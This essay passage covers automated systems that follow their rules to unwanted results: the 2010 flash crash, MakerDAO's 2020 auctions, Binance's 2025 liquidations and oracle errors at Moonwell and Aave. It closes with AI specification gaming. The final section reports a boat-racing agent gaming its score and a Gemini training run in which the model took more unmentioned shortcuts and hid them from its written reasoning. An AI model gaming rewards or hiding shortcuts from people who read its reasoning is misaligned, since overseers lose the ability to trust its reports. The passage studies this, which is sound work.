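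If each contract were resold five times, the effect would fade and volume would level off at about 13,000 contracts a minute. If each contract changed hands more than 11 times within a minute, it would add more than one contract to the next minute's sales, and the selling would grow without limit. The real market was less regular, but the program did speed up. At the average volume of the previous three days, it would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. It sold about 35,000 in the 13 minutes to 2:45, five times as fast. The turmoil was already adding to volume, so the program's sales do not explain the whole increase.

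### Passing contracts around

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold a position for long. They also included arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or funds that track the S&P 500, which spread the selling from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

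High-frequency traders soon reached the amount they were willing to hold and began to sell as well. With few other buyers, they sold largely to each other, which the joint report called a "hot-potato" effect. In 14 seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total volume, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. A program that measured volume would have registered this as a busy market.

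By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds.

The exchange had built the safeguard for stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. The safeguard pauses the market when a chain of these orders would move the price by more than a set limit, which for the E-mini was six index points. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Selling pressure eased in those five seconds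 and more buyers came in. The price steadied and began to rise, even though at 2:45 the program still had more than half of its 75,000 contracts left to sell.

The worst prices for individual shares came after futures prices had begun to recover. Many trading firms had programs that paused automatically when prices moved sharply, so that staff could check their data. This protected each firm, but it took buyers out of the market while stop-loss orders from ordinary investors kept arriving. Some of these orders could be filled only at placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46 p.m., at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 at 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60% from those at 2:40. A pause had helped the futures market because it stopped buyers and sellers together.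 Regulators have since adopted more halts that apply to everyone in a market.

### What the fast traders did

Kirilenko and his co-authors wanted to know whether the fastest programs had behaved unusually. Their records covered every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and identified the buying and selling accounts, more than 15,000 in all. They picked out accounts that bought and sold all day on 3 to 5 May but kept only small positions. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Accounts kept their label on 6 May whatever they did that day, so a firm that panicked would not drop out of its group.

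The two groups could not have absorbed the sale of 75,000 contracts, because their combined net holdings did not exceed 6,000 over the four days. While prices were falling on 6 May, long-term sellers sold about 34,000 contracts more than long-term buyers bought. Other traders bought most of the difference, and they probably included arbitrageurs who were selling shares at the same time.

Kirilenko and colleagues then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second. When the price fell, Market Makers usually bought, as expected of dealers, while High Frequency Traders usually sold, and did so quickly. On the three ordinary days, High Frequency Traders made 34% of the sales that accepted an existing buyer's price, but 55% of those that came just before the price dropped. During the crash, the Market Makers' pattern changed, but the High Frequency Traders' showed no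 significant change.

This makes it unlikely that the fast programs broke down or suddenly switched strategy, but it does not mean they were harmless. Shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, which coincided with a further large fall. On an ordinary day, buyers would have taken that many without much trouble. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The data cover only completed trades, so they cannot show whether these firms had also withdrawn orders that would otherwise have supported the price.

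### Did one seller cause it?

Most attendees at a trading conference covered by WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* doubted that one sale could do so much damage, and they blamed almost everyone else in the market as well. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* objects that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without a problem.

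That objection is weaker because this sale was not typical. The joint report found that it produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and the market was already unsettled that day. According to FIA, a futures industry association, E-mini volume between 2:30 and 3:00 p.m. was ten times the average. The joint report attributed the crash to the combination of a nervous market and a large automatic sale. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) likewise took the report to show that "there was no one culprit".

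In 2015 the US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of spoofing, which means placing large orders without intending to trade, so as to mislead others about supply and demand. They alleged that his sell orders had also contributed to the crash.

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this idea against the record of E-mini orders, including those that never led to a trade. In the hour before the crash, sell orders heavily outnumbered buy orders, but only at prices well away from the current one, which fits what Sarao was accused of. On the days they sampled, though, such distant orders had little or no relation to the price changes that followed. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, and added that he could not have foreseen it even if he had.

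Their evidence is good but cannot rule Sarao out, because they had no access to the trading programs running that day, and some of those programs may have reacted to distant orders. Their results do support the joint report's explanation, and in their simulation a large sale in similar conditions could produce a crash. This support is useful because the joint report drew partly on an early version of Kirilenko's study, so the agreement between those two is not independent evidence.

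A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, found signs that arbitrage between the futures and stock markets had broken down. Arbitrageurs normally connect the two markets, so a large seller in Chicago also benefits from buyers in the stock market. Without that connection, the seller had to rely on the few buyers in Chicago, and the sale became extremely costly. This explanation is compatible with the joint report's, and it suggests why the sale was too large for the market that day, although a connected market might have absorbed it.

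The cause of the recovery is also uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to carry a label marking them as delayed, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The labels appeared shortly after the five-second pause, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which of the two brought buyers back. Aldrich and colleagues called the finding preliminary and allowed that the pause may have been needed for the reports to be corrected. The pause is still the better-supported explanation, but it may not be the full one.

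On the evidence so far, the sale probably set off the crash, but only because buyers were already scarce and other programs passed on the selling pressure. The same order on a calm day might have cost Waddell & Reed some money without attracting attention.

### One faulty program and many working ones

Knight's code did not do what the firm intended. The firm wanted all eight servers to run the new code and every order to stop once it was filled. An engineer could have found the mistake by comparing the eighth server with the other seven, without knowing anything about the market, and fixed it by copying the right files to that server.

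The programs in the flash crash probably deviated very little from their instructions. The selling program was supposed to keep its sales to 9% of trading volume. High-frequency traders were supposed to keep their holdings small, arbitrageurs to buy where prices were low and sell where they were high, and stop-loss orders to sell when prices fell. Each rule makes sense for the firm or investor using it as long as enough other people are willing to trade, but nobody had specified what the rules should do in combination.

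The selling program comes closest to having a flaw of its own, because it was meant to limit its effect on the price but added to the fall. Its rule relied on high volume being a sign of willing buyers, which stopped being true on the afternoon when the seller most needed it to be. A minimum price would have stopped the program, but it would also have left Waddell & Reed without the protection it wanted if the market had kept falling.

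## Can code without a bug still do what nobody wanted?

The programs in the flash crash mostly followed their rules and still produced a result nobody wanted, and smart contracts that lend money have done the same. On 12 March 2020, a few bidders paid almost nothing for batches of 50 ether, each batch worth more than $5,500, in automatic auctions run by MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum. In its notice to voters that day, *Governance Polls*, MakerDAO said there had been "no hack, no bug".

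### What happens when a loan goes bad

MakerDAO's contracts issue Dai, a token designed to stay at one US dollar. To borrow, a user locks ether in a contract called a Vault as collateral, or security for the loan, and receives newly created Dai. Nobody checks the borrower's income or chases them for payment, so the collateral must be worth a good deal more than the debt. If its value drops below a set level, the contract automatically sells it to pay off the debt, a process called liquidation. Holders of a second token, MKR, vote on that level and on other settings.

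The sale is an auction, and the bidders, called keepers, bid using bots. They first raise their offers of Dai until one covers the debt. Then they compete to accept less ether for the same payment, and any leftover ether goes back to the borrower. In March 2020, a bid won if nobody beat it within 10 minutes.

Suppose a borrower locks up 50 ether, worth $9,700 at $194 each, and borrows 5,000 Dai. If the collateral must be worth at least 150% of the debt, liquidation can begin once ether falls below $150. Say the auction takes place at $140, when the 50 ether are worth $7,000. The table leaves out fees and penalties.

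| | Several bidders | One bidder, who offers almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dai the winner pays | 5,000 | About 0 |
| Ether the winner gets | 37 | 50 |
| Ether the borrower gets back | 13 | 0 |
| Debt left uncovered | 0 | 5,000 Dai |

The borrower keeps the 5,000 Dai in either case. If there are several bidders, the borrower also recovers 13 ether, worth $1,820. If there is only one, the borrower recovers nothing, and 5,000 Dai are in circulation with no collateral behind them.

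The auction had no minimum price, so it accepted bids close to zero. It relied on competition to raise them, since any second keeper could be expected to pay $1,000 for $7,000 worth of ether.

### Four keepers and 4,447 auctions

Ether fell from $194 to $111 on 12 March, a drop of 43% and its largest one-day loss up to then, according to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* So many people tried to move money at once that Ethereum could not process all their transactions. Those with higher fees went through first, and the rest were delayed or failed.

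MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reconstructs the next two days. Borrowers had an hour to add collateral or repay Dai before liquidation, and some could not get a transaction through in time. The contracts liquidated about 1,200 Vaults in 4,447 auctions.

Only four keepers were active. The Maker Foundation, which supported the system's development, ran one of them, but technical trouble stopped its bot from bidding for several hours. Another keeper ran out of Dai and also stopped bidding for hours. The other two bid just above zero, and in many auctions nobody bid against them.

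Keepers had to pay in Dai, and after winning an auction they needed time to turn the ether back into Dai before they could bid again. Borrowers trying to save their Vaults needed Dai too. It became so scarce that its price reached almost $1.13. The fall in ether's price had therefore started thousands of auctions and made it harder to bid in them.

MakerDAO's oracles malfunctioned and reported the lower prices late, but this helped because it gave borrowers more time to add collateral and keepers more time to find Dai.

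The auctions left a shortfall of about 5.4 million Dai. The contracts covered it as designed, by creating and selling new MKR, which reduced the value of existing holders' MKR. By 29 March they had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai. The research team Whiterabbit counted 1,462 liquidations in which the buyer paid practically nothing, with losses of $8.325 million, according to an opinion article on cryptonewz (2020). That roughly equals the value of 1,462 batches of 50 ether at $114 per ether, so the figure probably covers all the ether sold for practically nothing. If so, it overlaps with the shortfall, and adding the two would count some losses twice.

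MKR holders quickly voted to give keepers more time to answer a bid. They also raised the auction batch size from 50 to 500 ether so that a crash would start fewer auctions and need fewer transactions, and they began accepting USDC as collateral, a dollar token whose value does not depend on the price of ether. These changes dealt with the congestion and the shortage of Dai, but could not guarantee a second bidder. MakerDAO acknowledged that it still needed more keepers with better equipment.

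Some people suspected a coordinated attack, but MakerDAO said there was not enough evidence to confirm or rule it out. The contracts would have sold the ether the same way whether the two keepers had planned it or had just noticed that nobody else was bidding.

"No bug" fairly describes the code, but MakerDAO was less convincing when it blamed "a brutal storm of external realities". Angry users asked why its voters had earlier cut the minimum bid duration from three days to 10 minutes. Three days would have outlasted the worst of the congestion, but it would also have tied up keepers' Dai while the price of ether kept moving, which might have discouraged some from bidding. The shorter time was therefore not obviously careless, but voters had chosen it, and it left very little room for network delays.

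### October 2025 and the price on one exchange

On 10 October 2025 US President Donald Trump said he would impose an additional 100% tariff on China, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, a record, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). The positions were leveraged, meaning traders had borrowed money to make larger bets than they could otherwise afford. A trader with $1,000 of collateral might hold a $10,000 position, so traders lost much less than $19 billion of their own money.

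Much of this happened on exchanges that companies run on their own servers. Their programs do the same job as MakerDAO's contracts, closing a trader's position when the collateral no longer covers the possible losses. Each program therefore needs a price for the collateral, and Binance, the largest exchange, took that price from its own market.

Three of the tokens that Binance accepted as collateral were worth much less there than elsewhere that evening. USDe, issued by Ethena Labs, is designed to stay close to $1. WBETH represents ether that its owners have locked up to earn rewards, and BNSOL does the same for SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. CoinDesk's *How CCIX Performed During Crypto's Largest Liquidation Event* reports that USDe fell to 65 cents on Binance, WBETH to $450 and BNSOL to $35. USDe fell only to 92 cents on Bybit, another exchange, and stayed close to $1 on Curve,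 a trading service built from smart contracts.

Suppose a trader has deposited 10,000 USDe, has lost $5,000 on a bet, and must have at least $2,000 of collateral left.

| Price the program uses for USDe | Value of 10,000 USDe | Left after the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00, about the price on Curve | $10,000 | $5,000 | The position stays open |
| $0.92, the low on Bybit | $9,200 | $4,200 | The position stays open |
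| $0.65, the low on Binance | $6,500 | $1,500 | The program liquidates the position |

The trader makes the same bet and loses the same amount on it in every row. If the program also sells the USDe on Binance, it pushes the price there down further and can endanger the next trader's position.

There is a case for using the local price, because the exchange would get that price if it had to sell the collateral on its own market that minute. Normally arbitrageurs keep the local price close to prices elsewhere. On 10 October, congestion and a jump in fees on the Ethereum network delayed the arbitrageurs, according to MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026).

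Binance had already decided to change the rule for two of the three tokens. On 6 October, Binance (2025) announced a new price index for WBETH and BNSOL. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* explains that the tokens' value as collateral would depend on the ether or SOL behind them. After the crash, Binance brought the change forward to 11 October. It had evidently seen a reason to stop using the market price, though it may not have foreseen the danger of a crash like this one.

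Binance paid about $283 million to users whose collateral it had marked down in this way. The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* puts the affected period at 40 minutes, from 21:36 to 22:16 UTC. Two days later Binance offered another $300 million to users who had suffered forced liquidations and $100 million in cheap loans to institutions, as Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reports.

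### Did Binance cause the crash?

Binance accepted that its index had given too much weight to its own market, but denied that this caused the crash. In a January 2026 report, summarised by cryptonewz (2026), it blamed the tariff news, heavy borrowing and a lack of buyers, and said that about 75% of liquidations came before its prices for the three tokens went wrong. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusations "far-fetched", according to Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026).

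Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, blamed "irresponsible marketing campaigns". CoinGecko says he meant a Binance promotion that paid 12% a year on USDe. On this view, Binance had encouraged customers to hold a token that was riskier than it looked. The Defiant put more of the blame on Binance's reliance on its own prices, which it said had turned a local shortage of buyers into a crisis across the exchange.

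The order of events supports Binance on the main point. The tariff announcement and the general fall came first, and prices also dropped on exchanges that did not use Binance's index. But the 75% figure comes from Binance and is hard to check. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), a study of seven crypto crashes, relied on indirect measures because Binance no longer publishes its detailed liquidation records. Even if the figure is right, a quarter of the liquidations came afterwards, and some of those positions would have survived at Bybit's or Curve's prices. Xu competes with Binance for customers, and a promotion that led people to hold USDe does not explain why the token fell so much further on one exchange than on others.

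The lending system Aave, which runs on smart contracts, had made the opposite choice. It fixed the price of USDe to that of USDT, a larger dollar token, regardless of what USDe was trading for. LlamaRisk's *When Pricing Breaks* (2025) credits this with preventing mass wrongful liquidations, though LlamaRisk gets part of its funding from Aave. Less than a week later, in *[ARFC] Ethena USDe Risk Oracle and Automated Freeze Guardian* (2025), LlamaRisk proposed replacing the fixed price.

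A price of 65 cents may reflect a brief shortage of buyers on one exchange, as it did in October, or the loss of Ethena's reserves. If the reserves were gone, Aave's contracts would still value USDe at about a dollar, and lenders would be left with bad debt (loans that the collateral no longer covers), as Blockworks points out. Binance's rule would protect the lender in that case. Neither rule distinguishes between the two situations, because each uses a single price.

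### Two wrong settings in early 2026

On 15 February 2026, Moonwell, another lender that uses smart contracts, switched to a new price setting for cbETH. The exchange Coinbase issues this token, which represents ether plus the rewards it has earned. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether. The oracle should have multiplied this by the dollar price of ether, but the new setting left out this step, so the oracle reported $1.12 for a token worth about $2,200.

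The lending contracts worked properly with this number. They treated borrowers' collateral as almost worthless and let liquidators take 1,096 cbETH, according to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*. Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt. About 181 borrowers lost some $2.68 million in total, net of the debts they no longer owed, which Moonwell proposed to repay, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). Staff noticed the error and limited new loans within minutes, but correcting the price required a vote and waiting period totaling five days, and liquidations continued in the meantime.

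AI helped write the change, whose record names Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as co-author with a Moonwell developer. It is less clear whether the model wrote the wrong setting. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous article, blames the AI but lists its recorded contributions as edits to other parts of the code. The security auditor who first blamed the model later softened this and said that senior developers could have made the same mistake, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. The stronger criticism is that Moonwell didn't test whether the price was plausible. Such a test would have caught the error whoever wrote it.

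Less than a month later, two safety rules at Aave combined to cause losses. Aave lends against wstETH, a token that represents a slowly growing amount of staked ether. In March 2026 one wstETH was worth about 1.23 staked ether. Aave caps the exchange rate it will believe, so that nobody can inflate the price and borrow too much:

cap = reference rate + growth allowed since the reference date

A second rule limits increases in the reference rate to 3% every three days, so that a bad update cannot raise the cap too far. On 10 March, an automated program run by Chaos Labs, Aave's risk manager, tried to replace an old reference with the rate from seven days earlier and that day's date.

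| | Before | What the program wanted | What the contract recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference rate | 1.1572 | 1.2282 | 1.1919, the most the 3% limit allowed |
| Reference date | More than a year old | Seven days earlier | Seven days earlier |

The date was updated in full but the rate only in part, so the contract added seven days' growth to a rate that was far too low and arrived at a cap of 1.1939, about 2.85% below the true value. Some borrowers had less than a 3% margin of safety, and the contracts liquidated 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that liquidators gained about 499 ether. Aave had no bad debt and planned to compensate the borrowers, partly with ether it had recovered.

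Chaos Labs accepted responsibility but denied that the design was at fault. In a follow-up, it called the incident a "narrow edge case" that arose because nobody had updated the reference rate for over a year. It also said the cap had worked for about two years without harm. With normal updates, the rate would have needed to rise by less than 0.1% a week, far below the limit, but this update needed a rise of 6.1%.

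LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) answered that the 3% limit was a known and fixed part of the contract, that a trial run would have revealed the problem, and that this was the program's first update. LlamaRisk stood to gain from this argument because it was also asking for the power to approve such updates, but its account of the cause is more persuasive. The cap had worked for two years, but that is little evidence about a program that had never updated it before.

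### Assumptions that hold on ordinary days

MakerDAO's auction needed a second bidder, and Binance's valuation needed arbitrageurs to keep its prices in line with those on other exchanges. Neither program checked that it had them. MakerDAO later explained that it had expected challenges to the zero bids "under normal market conditions", but nobody had been able to make them.

Both assumptions are hard to test because the event that triggers the rule can also make them false. MakerDAO's contracts have to auction a thousand Vaults in a day only when ether is falling fast, and that is when the network is likely to be crowded and Dai scarce. Successful auctions on quiet days are therefore little evidence that auctions will work in a crash. Kjaeer (2021), in *Quantitative analysis of makerDAOs liquidation system*, found that the mechanism worked well most of the time but ran into difficulties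 under stress.

The problems at Aave and Moonwell did not require a crash. Aave's program relied on the contract accepting the new rate in full, which it would have done if someone had kept the old rate up to date. At Moonwell, the new price was wrong from the start, and nobody checked what price the change would produce before reviewers and voters approved it.

One could call all four cases bugs, but in different senses. At Aave and Moonwell, someone could have found the mistake by comparing the new setting with the contract's own limit or with the market price. An engineer who compared MakerDAO's code with its auction rules would have found nothing wrong, and Binance's program used the price it was built to use. Calling those two cases bugs means saying that the rules themselves should have been different. That is reasonable, but other rules carry assumptions too. For example, if an auction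 has to wait for a second bidder, the ether may lose so much value in the meantime that it no longer covers the debt.

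## Why is it so hard to write down what was meant?

MakerDAO's voters wanted auctions to cover bad loans, but in a crash the rules they had approved let ether sell for almost nothing. People worried about this kind of failure long before smart contracts existed. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener compared automatic machines to the magic in old stories, which grants a wish exactly as the speaker worded it.

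### Wishes granted to the letter

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs about a talisman that grants wishes. A father uses it to ask for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The father gets the exact sum he asked for, but he had not thought to add that nobody should die for it.

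Wiener also gave examples that involve no magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output may make so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns from war games when to launch missiles may win on points but destroy its own country if the scoring leaves out what its people want. Wiener wrote that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt should be sure that its purpose is what they really desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

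He also used a comparison from neurology to explain why an off switch may not help. A patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles but fall over because the body does not sense its own position. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may be able to stop it but not know in time that they should. Knight Capital's staff were in roughly this position in 2012, since they could disconnect the router but could not tell which system was at fault. The DAO's members had the opposite problem, closer to paralysis, because they could see the ether leaving but could not stop it.

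Wiener rejected the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. His evidence included IBM's checkers program, which could beat its programmer, Arthur Samuel, after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Samuel defended the belief in the journal *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions a machine seemed to have were either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or derived from them by rules the programmer had laid down.

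Samuel (1981) still held this view two decades later. Commenting on an older, calmer paper by Wiener, he accused those who shared Wiener's later fears of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred the older paper's view that the danger of machines lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

Samuel's description fits smart contracts better than it fits his own checkers program, because the contracts learn nothing and people write every instruction. But when Samuel says "as specified in advance", he treats what a programmer wrote as what the programmer wanted. Knight's employees had written all the code that ran on 1 August 2012, and none of them wanted the firm to end up with $3.5 billion of shares. Samuel was right about where a machine's instructions come from, but that does not settle Wiener's question of whether the instructions match what people wanted. Wiener put more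 weight on learning and originality than his argument needed, since the bottle factory ruins its owner without either.

Samuel's remark about the genie does point to a weakness in the stories, though. The talisman could have brought the father the £200 in many ways, and it used one of the cruellest. But once the courier had recorded a delivery, the escrow's code allowed only one payment, which was to Tomas for the brick.

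### Too many values to list

Buterin defined theft or loss in a smart contract as a difference between implementation and intent. He then argued that nobody can remove this difference completely, because intent is too complex to state in full.

He took this idea from AI safety research, which describes it with two terms. "Complexity of value" means that people care about too many things for a short formula to cover. "Fragility of value" means that a formula can cover most of these things and still lead to a terrible result because it leaves one out. In Buterin's example, someone tells a superintelligent AI to cure cancer. It gets 99.99% of the way with molecular biology, then finds that it can reach 100% by causing human extinction. If the instruction forbids killing, it freezes everyone instead, reasoning that this isn't killing because it could still wake them up.

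Buterin then tried to state a much more modest wish, that nobody should be able to "just steal 10000 ETH from a DAO". A program cannot block every transfer of 10,000 ether, because the members may have approved one in return for useful work. If it allows approved transfers, it needs a definition of approval that excludes manipulated votes, which requires a definition of manipulation. Even a contract that lets any stranger become its owner and collect the fees might be working properly, if that is part of a game. He concluded that no theorem can prove a contract fair, because the list of claims that define fairness might be so long that it contained a bug of its own.

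The same thing happens on a small scale with the camera. Suppose the escrow's programmer tries to add terms that express what Ines meant by "delivered".

| Term added to the escrow | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The parcel must weigh as much as the camera | Tomas sends an empty box | Tomas sends a brick of the right weight |
| The courier must scan the camera's serial number | Tomas sends a brick | The camera has the right number and a broken shutter |
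| A repair shop must test the camera first | Tomas sends a broken camera | The shop belongs to a friend of Tomas |

Each term replaces what Ines wants with something a service can measure and record on the blockchain. The last term also brings back a third party whose judgement both sides have to trust, which they chose a smart contract to avoid.

Buterin's argument works well for words like "fair", but it explains the losses he was writing about less well. Most of the failures on his list were ordinary mistakes, such as mixed-up names, data that should have been secret, and payments that ran out of gas. The DAO appeared twice, once for its repeated payments and once for subtler weaknesses in its incentives, which people could not agree to call bugs. Only the incentives raise hard questions about what people value. The repeated payments broke a simple rule, that a member may withdraw their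 share once, and a programmer could have checked the code against that rule.

Buterin accepted that authors can narrow the gap between intent and code in cases like this. One of his examples was a contract that guarantees its users either the tokens they were promised or a full refund. The complexity of intent matters more in the cases from 2020 and 2025, where the authors would have had to define in advance a fair price during a crash.

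His definition also assumes that everyone involved had the same intent. When USDe fell on Binance, traders who had deposited it wanted the exchange to value it at the higher prices elsewhere, while a lender left holding it would have wanted Binance's own price. More careful wording could not have satisfied both, because they disagreed about who should bear the risk.

### What code means depends on who runs it

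Grimmelmann (2019), in *All smart contracts are ambiguous*, argues that code only hides ambiguity, because a program has meaning only in a programming language, and the language means what its users agree it means. This contradicts supporters of smart contracts, who often say that code is unambiguous because a computer runs a program in only one way, while a judge may read a paper contract in several.

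James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, begins with a court case about 100,000 pounds of chicken. The buyer said "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling and frying, and the seller said it meant any chicken. The court looked at dictionaries, the negotiations, the habits of the trade, government standards and market prices, and found evidence on both sides. The buyer had to prove the narrower meaning, and so lost. The contract could have specified "young chicken suitable for broiling", but the parties might then have argued about the temperature of the grill.

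Code has a definite result only under the rules of its language, and people choose and change those rules. In Python, 2**3 gives 8 because Guido van Rossum, who created the language, decided in 1991 that two asterisks would mean "to the power of". If he had chosen them for multiplication, the same expression would give 6. Python's rule for division has since changed, so 3/2 gives 1 in Python 2.7.15, which drops the remainder, and 1.5 in Python 3.7.1. The expression alone doesn't show which version its author had in mind.

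The people who run a blockchain's network decide which rules apply. Grimmelmann writes that ordinary language drifts slowly, but the languages of blockchains have "occasional earthquakes". In 2017 Bitcoin's users disagreed about how much data a block of transactions could hold, and the network split. A 32-megabyte block is now valid on Bitcoin Cash but invalid on Bitcoin. The DAO's terms referred to the code on "the Ethereum blockchain", which meant one ledger when the fund's sale opened. After the fund's loss led to a fork, the phrase could mean either of two ledgers by the end of July 2016.

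This is a good reason to doubt that code can be the final word on an agreement, but it explains little about how The DAO lost its ether. On 17 June every node ran the contract and got the same balances, and people disputed whether that result should stand. A second possible meaning appeared only a month later, when most users changed their software. Grimmelmann argues only that perfect clarity is impossible even in theory, and he accepts that code is usually far more definite than English once people have agreed on how to run it.

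Ambiguity probably enters more often through oracles, because they have to fit the outside world into the code's categories. A contract that pays for chicken on delivery can specify the payment exactly, but someone still has to report that chicken has arrived, and whoever makes the report decides whether an old hen counts.

### Why contracts have gaps

The escrow's programmer was trying to write what economists call a complete contingent contract, which states what each party receives for every possible action in every possible state of the world. It can be thought of as a function w(a, s) that gives the payment for action a in state s. If 20 yes-or-no facts affect a deal, there are 2²⁰ possible states, or 1,048,576. One rule can cover many states at once, but the author has to know which facts matter.

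Real contracts are far from complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, give the example of a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday. The promise does not mention a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, collected the reasons economists have found for such gaps. Nobody can think of everything, and writing terms for events that will probably never happen takes time and money. Some facts, such as the contents of Tomas's box, are of no use in a contract because nobody can observe or prove them at a reasonable cost. A party may also know that a term is missing and keep quiet, because mentioning it would give away valuable information. A person who finds a flaw in a smart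 contract and hopes to profit from it has the same reason to say nothing.

People also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate when they know more, or expect a court to supply the missing term later, when it will have better information than anyone has at the start. Grimmelmann quotes the sociologist Karen Levy, who argues that vague terms help people adapt to new circumstances and keep a working relationship going.

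Whoever writes a smart contract gives up most of this freedom. If nobody can change the code, the parties can negotiate a new contract for the future but cannot alter the one that holds the money. A court may order one party to repay the other, but it cannot fill in a missing line before the payment goes out. The writer therefore has to settle questions at the start that a lawyer could sensibly leave open. MakerDAO's voters had to choose a length for every auction before they knew the conditions it would run under, whereas a human auctioneer could have seen the empty room and postponed the sale. An upgradeable contract restores some of the freedom, but its users have to trust whoever can change the code.

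### Walking round the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that people can live with incomplete contracts because they do not rely on the written terms alone. In an example they borrow from AI safety research, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker whose contract also paid by the box and didn't mention vases would walk round it.

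The worker avoids the vase because her contract has unwritten terms. If she breaks it, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she will probably feel ashamed. Courts and customs supply these terms, and both sides know this when they make the agreement. The employer does not have to list every fragile object in the building, and the worker can assume that nobody will blame her for unmoved boxes if the employer locks her out.

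Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing such customs into the robot's reward is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because what is right depends on the setting. If the boxes contain equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. If the patients believe the vase is sacred and that breaking it will stop them recovering, the right choice may change again. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want researchers to build AI systems that can consult the norms around them, as the worker does.

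A smart contract can use information only from the accounts and oracles specified in its code. The clerk might have held back the money when Ines phoned about the brick, but that would have meant applying an unwritten term. The escrow couldn't do the same because it had no source for such a term.

The vase example makes people look more considerate than they often are. Whoever took 3.6 million ether from The DAO could have guessed that the other members had not meant to hand it over. The bidders who paid almost nothing for 50 ether at a time knew what ether was worth. People follow unwritten terms partly because they expect penalties for breaking them, and the owner of an anonymous account may not expect any. Even people who can expect penalties may exploit a badly written rule. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat economists' 1994 example of a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed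 repair, which leads them to mislead customers about what needs repairing.

### Systems that learn from a score

Those mechanics meet the letter of an objective and miss its purpose. AI researchers call this specification gaming when a trained system does it. In a well-known case, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle, hitting the targets that earned points, instead of finishing the race. In this kind of training, called reinforcement learning, the system tries many actions, and those that score well become more likely. If circling earns more points than racing, the system learns to circle, even if nobody noticed beforehand that the scoring favored it.

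Google measured a less obvious case while developing its Gemini 4 Argon model. Such models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to see how a model reached its result. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

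| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Words about cheating in the written reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

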